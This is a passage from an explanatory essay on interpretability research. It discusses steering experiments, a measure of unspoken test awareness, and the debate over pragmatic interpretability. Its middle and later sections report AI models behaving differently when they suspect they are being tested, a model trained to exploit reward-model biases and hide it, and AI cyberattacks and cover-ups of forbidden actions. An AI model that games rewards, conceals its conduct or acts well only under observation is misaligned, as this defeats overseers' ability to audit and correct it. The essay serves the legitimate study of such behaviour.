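| Rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit" | It had planned the rhyme by the end of the first line | Steering from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time |
| Gave an even number when asked for an odd one | It represented even numbers as rewarded | Steering from "reward" to "penalty" produced more odd numbers |

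The training data is the most independent of these checks because it does not come from the activations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages, and the new language appeared in the explanations long before the model used it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found them. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they caused the behaviour.

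For the steering checks, the researchers edited an explanation, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The reward experiment is the more convincing one. Its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The edit replaced reward with penalty and did not mention odd numbers, yet the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. This resembles the tests on running states, where an edit has to change a later result in the way its meaning requires. But the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

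In the rhyme experiment, the result depended on the type of intervention. Adding the difference, scaled to half the length of the original activation, eliminated "rabbit", but replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be lost in an imperfect reconstruction. In the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where earlier work had located the plan. The evidence for a stored rhyme is therefore stronger for Haiku 3.5 than for Opus 4.6.

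### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The explanations also indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a scenario as a test without saying so. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the model as aware if any explanation referred to a test. Nobody can observe this awareness directly, so they checked whether the measure changed when it should.

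They first compared tests with real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Next, they steered with a vector for evaluation awareness. In all six evaluations, the measure rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in each, although some differences were within the noise.

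These results are good evidence that the explanations pick up information related to testing. They are weaker evidence that this information affects the model's behaviour, because later layers may not use it, as with probes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that an explanation might include the explaining model's own inferences from the activation.

The percentages also don't estimate how strongly the model suspects a test. If each explanation had a 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others, the measure would flag about 39% of responses. The measure can also miss cases. In the blackmail evaluation, it detected less awareness than appeared in the model's written reasoning, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage. Even the explanations for tokens next to an explicit statement about being tested did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente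 and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparisons.

### Whether usefulness is enough

Anthropic had evidence that evaluation awareness affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. In pre-release tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) present this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as an example of what interpretability research should do. Their team at Google DeepMind has given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks and now judges methods by how well they perform on measurable safety-related tasks. Nanda (2025) adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

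Nanda and colleagues call such a task a proxy task. It is worth choosing only if success would convince researchers that they had made progress on the real problem. The team reached this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it spent months improving how accurately these reconstruct activations, without learning what a given level of accuracy meant for understanding the model. It learned more from concrete tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team does not dismiss more ambitious research, but thinks a nearly complete understanding of a network is still far off.

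Joshi and colleagues reply that researchers also need to say when success on a proxy task should carry over to new conditions. They propose stating the exact quantity of interest, the interventions that would measure it, and the alternative explanations that the evidence cannot separate. They describe causal inference as a complement to the pragmatic approach.

The 8% figure measures how often the model misbehaves after an edit, whereas the auditors want to know how often the unedited model would misbehave if it took the situation to be real. The two rates are the same only if the subtraction removes evaluation awareness completely and changes nothing else. The 8% figure would be too high if the edit also made the model less careful, and could be too low if some awareness remained. Subtracting random vectors of equal length would help test for the first problem. To test for the second, auditors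 could make the scenarios more realistic without editing activations and see whether misbehaviour rises in the same way.

A pragmatic use of steering can still depend on a native-use claim. An audit's conclusion is about the unedited model, so auditors have to establish that evaluation awareness was lowering the rate of misbehaviour in the original runs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a proxy task with a known answer, in which an AI agent had to find the cause of a model's strange behaviour. The model was a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its responses, and to hide that it was doing so. With natural language explanations, the agent could succeed even without access to the training data. But the explanations came from a layer where earlier research had found a relevant feature. Explanations from a later layer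 mentioned individual biases without identifying the scoring system as their common source. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use, so the choice of layer is one of the conditions that Joshi and colleagues would want researchers to state.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted over the past year from long-term work on complete explanations to more pragmatic research that should help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One priority is to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks that AI systems carried out on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another is to monitor misalignment that models do not put into words. This monitoring has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems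 without writing out its reasoning.

Finding the root cause of an attack means explaining a particular run that nobody steered. Showing that adding a state such as desperation can produce an attack does not establish that the state caused the attack in that run. Investigators with access to the model could rerun the recorded conversation many times from just before the attack, leaving the suspected state alone in some reruns and setting it to its usual level in others, and compare how often the attack occurs.
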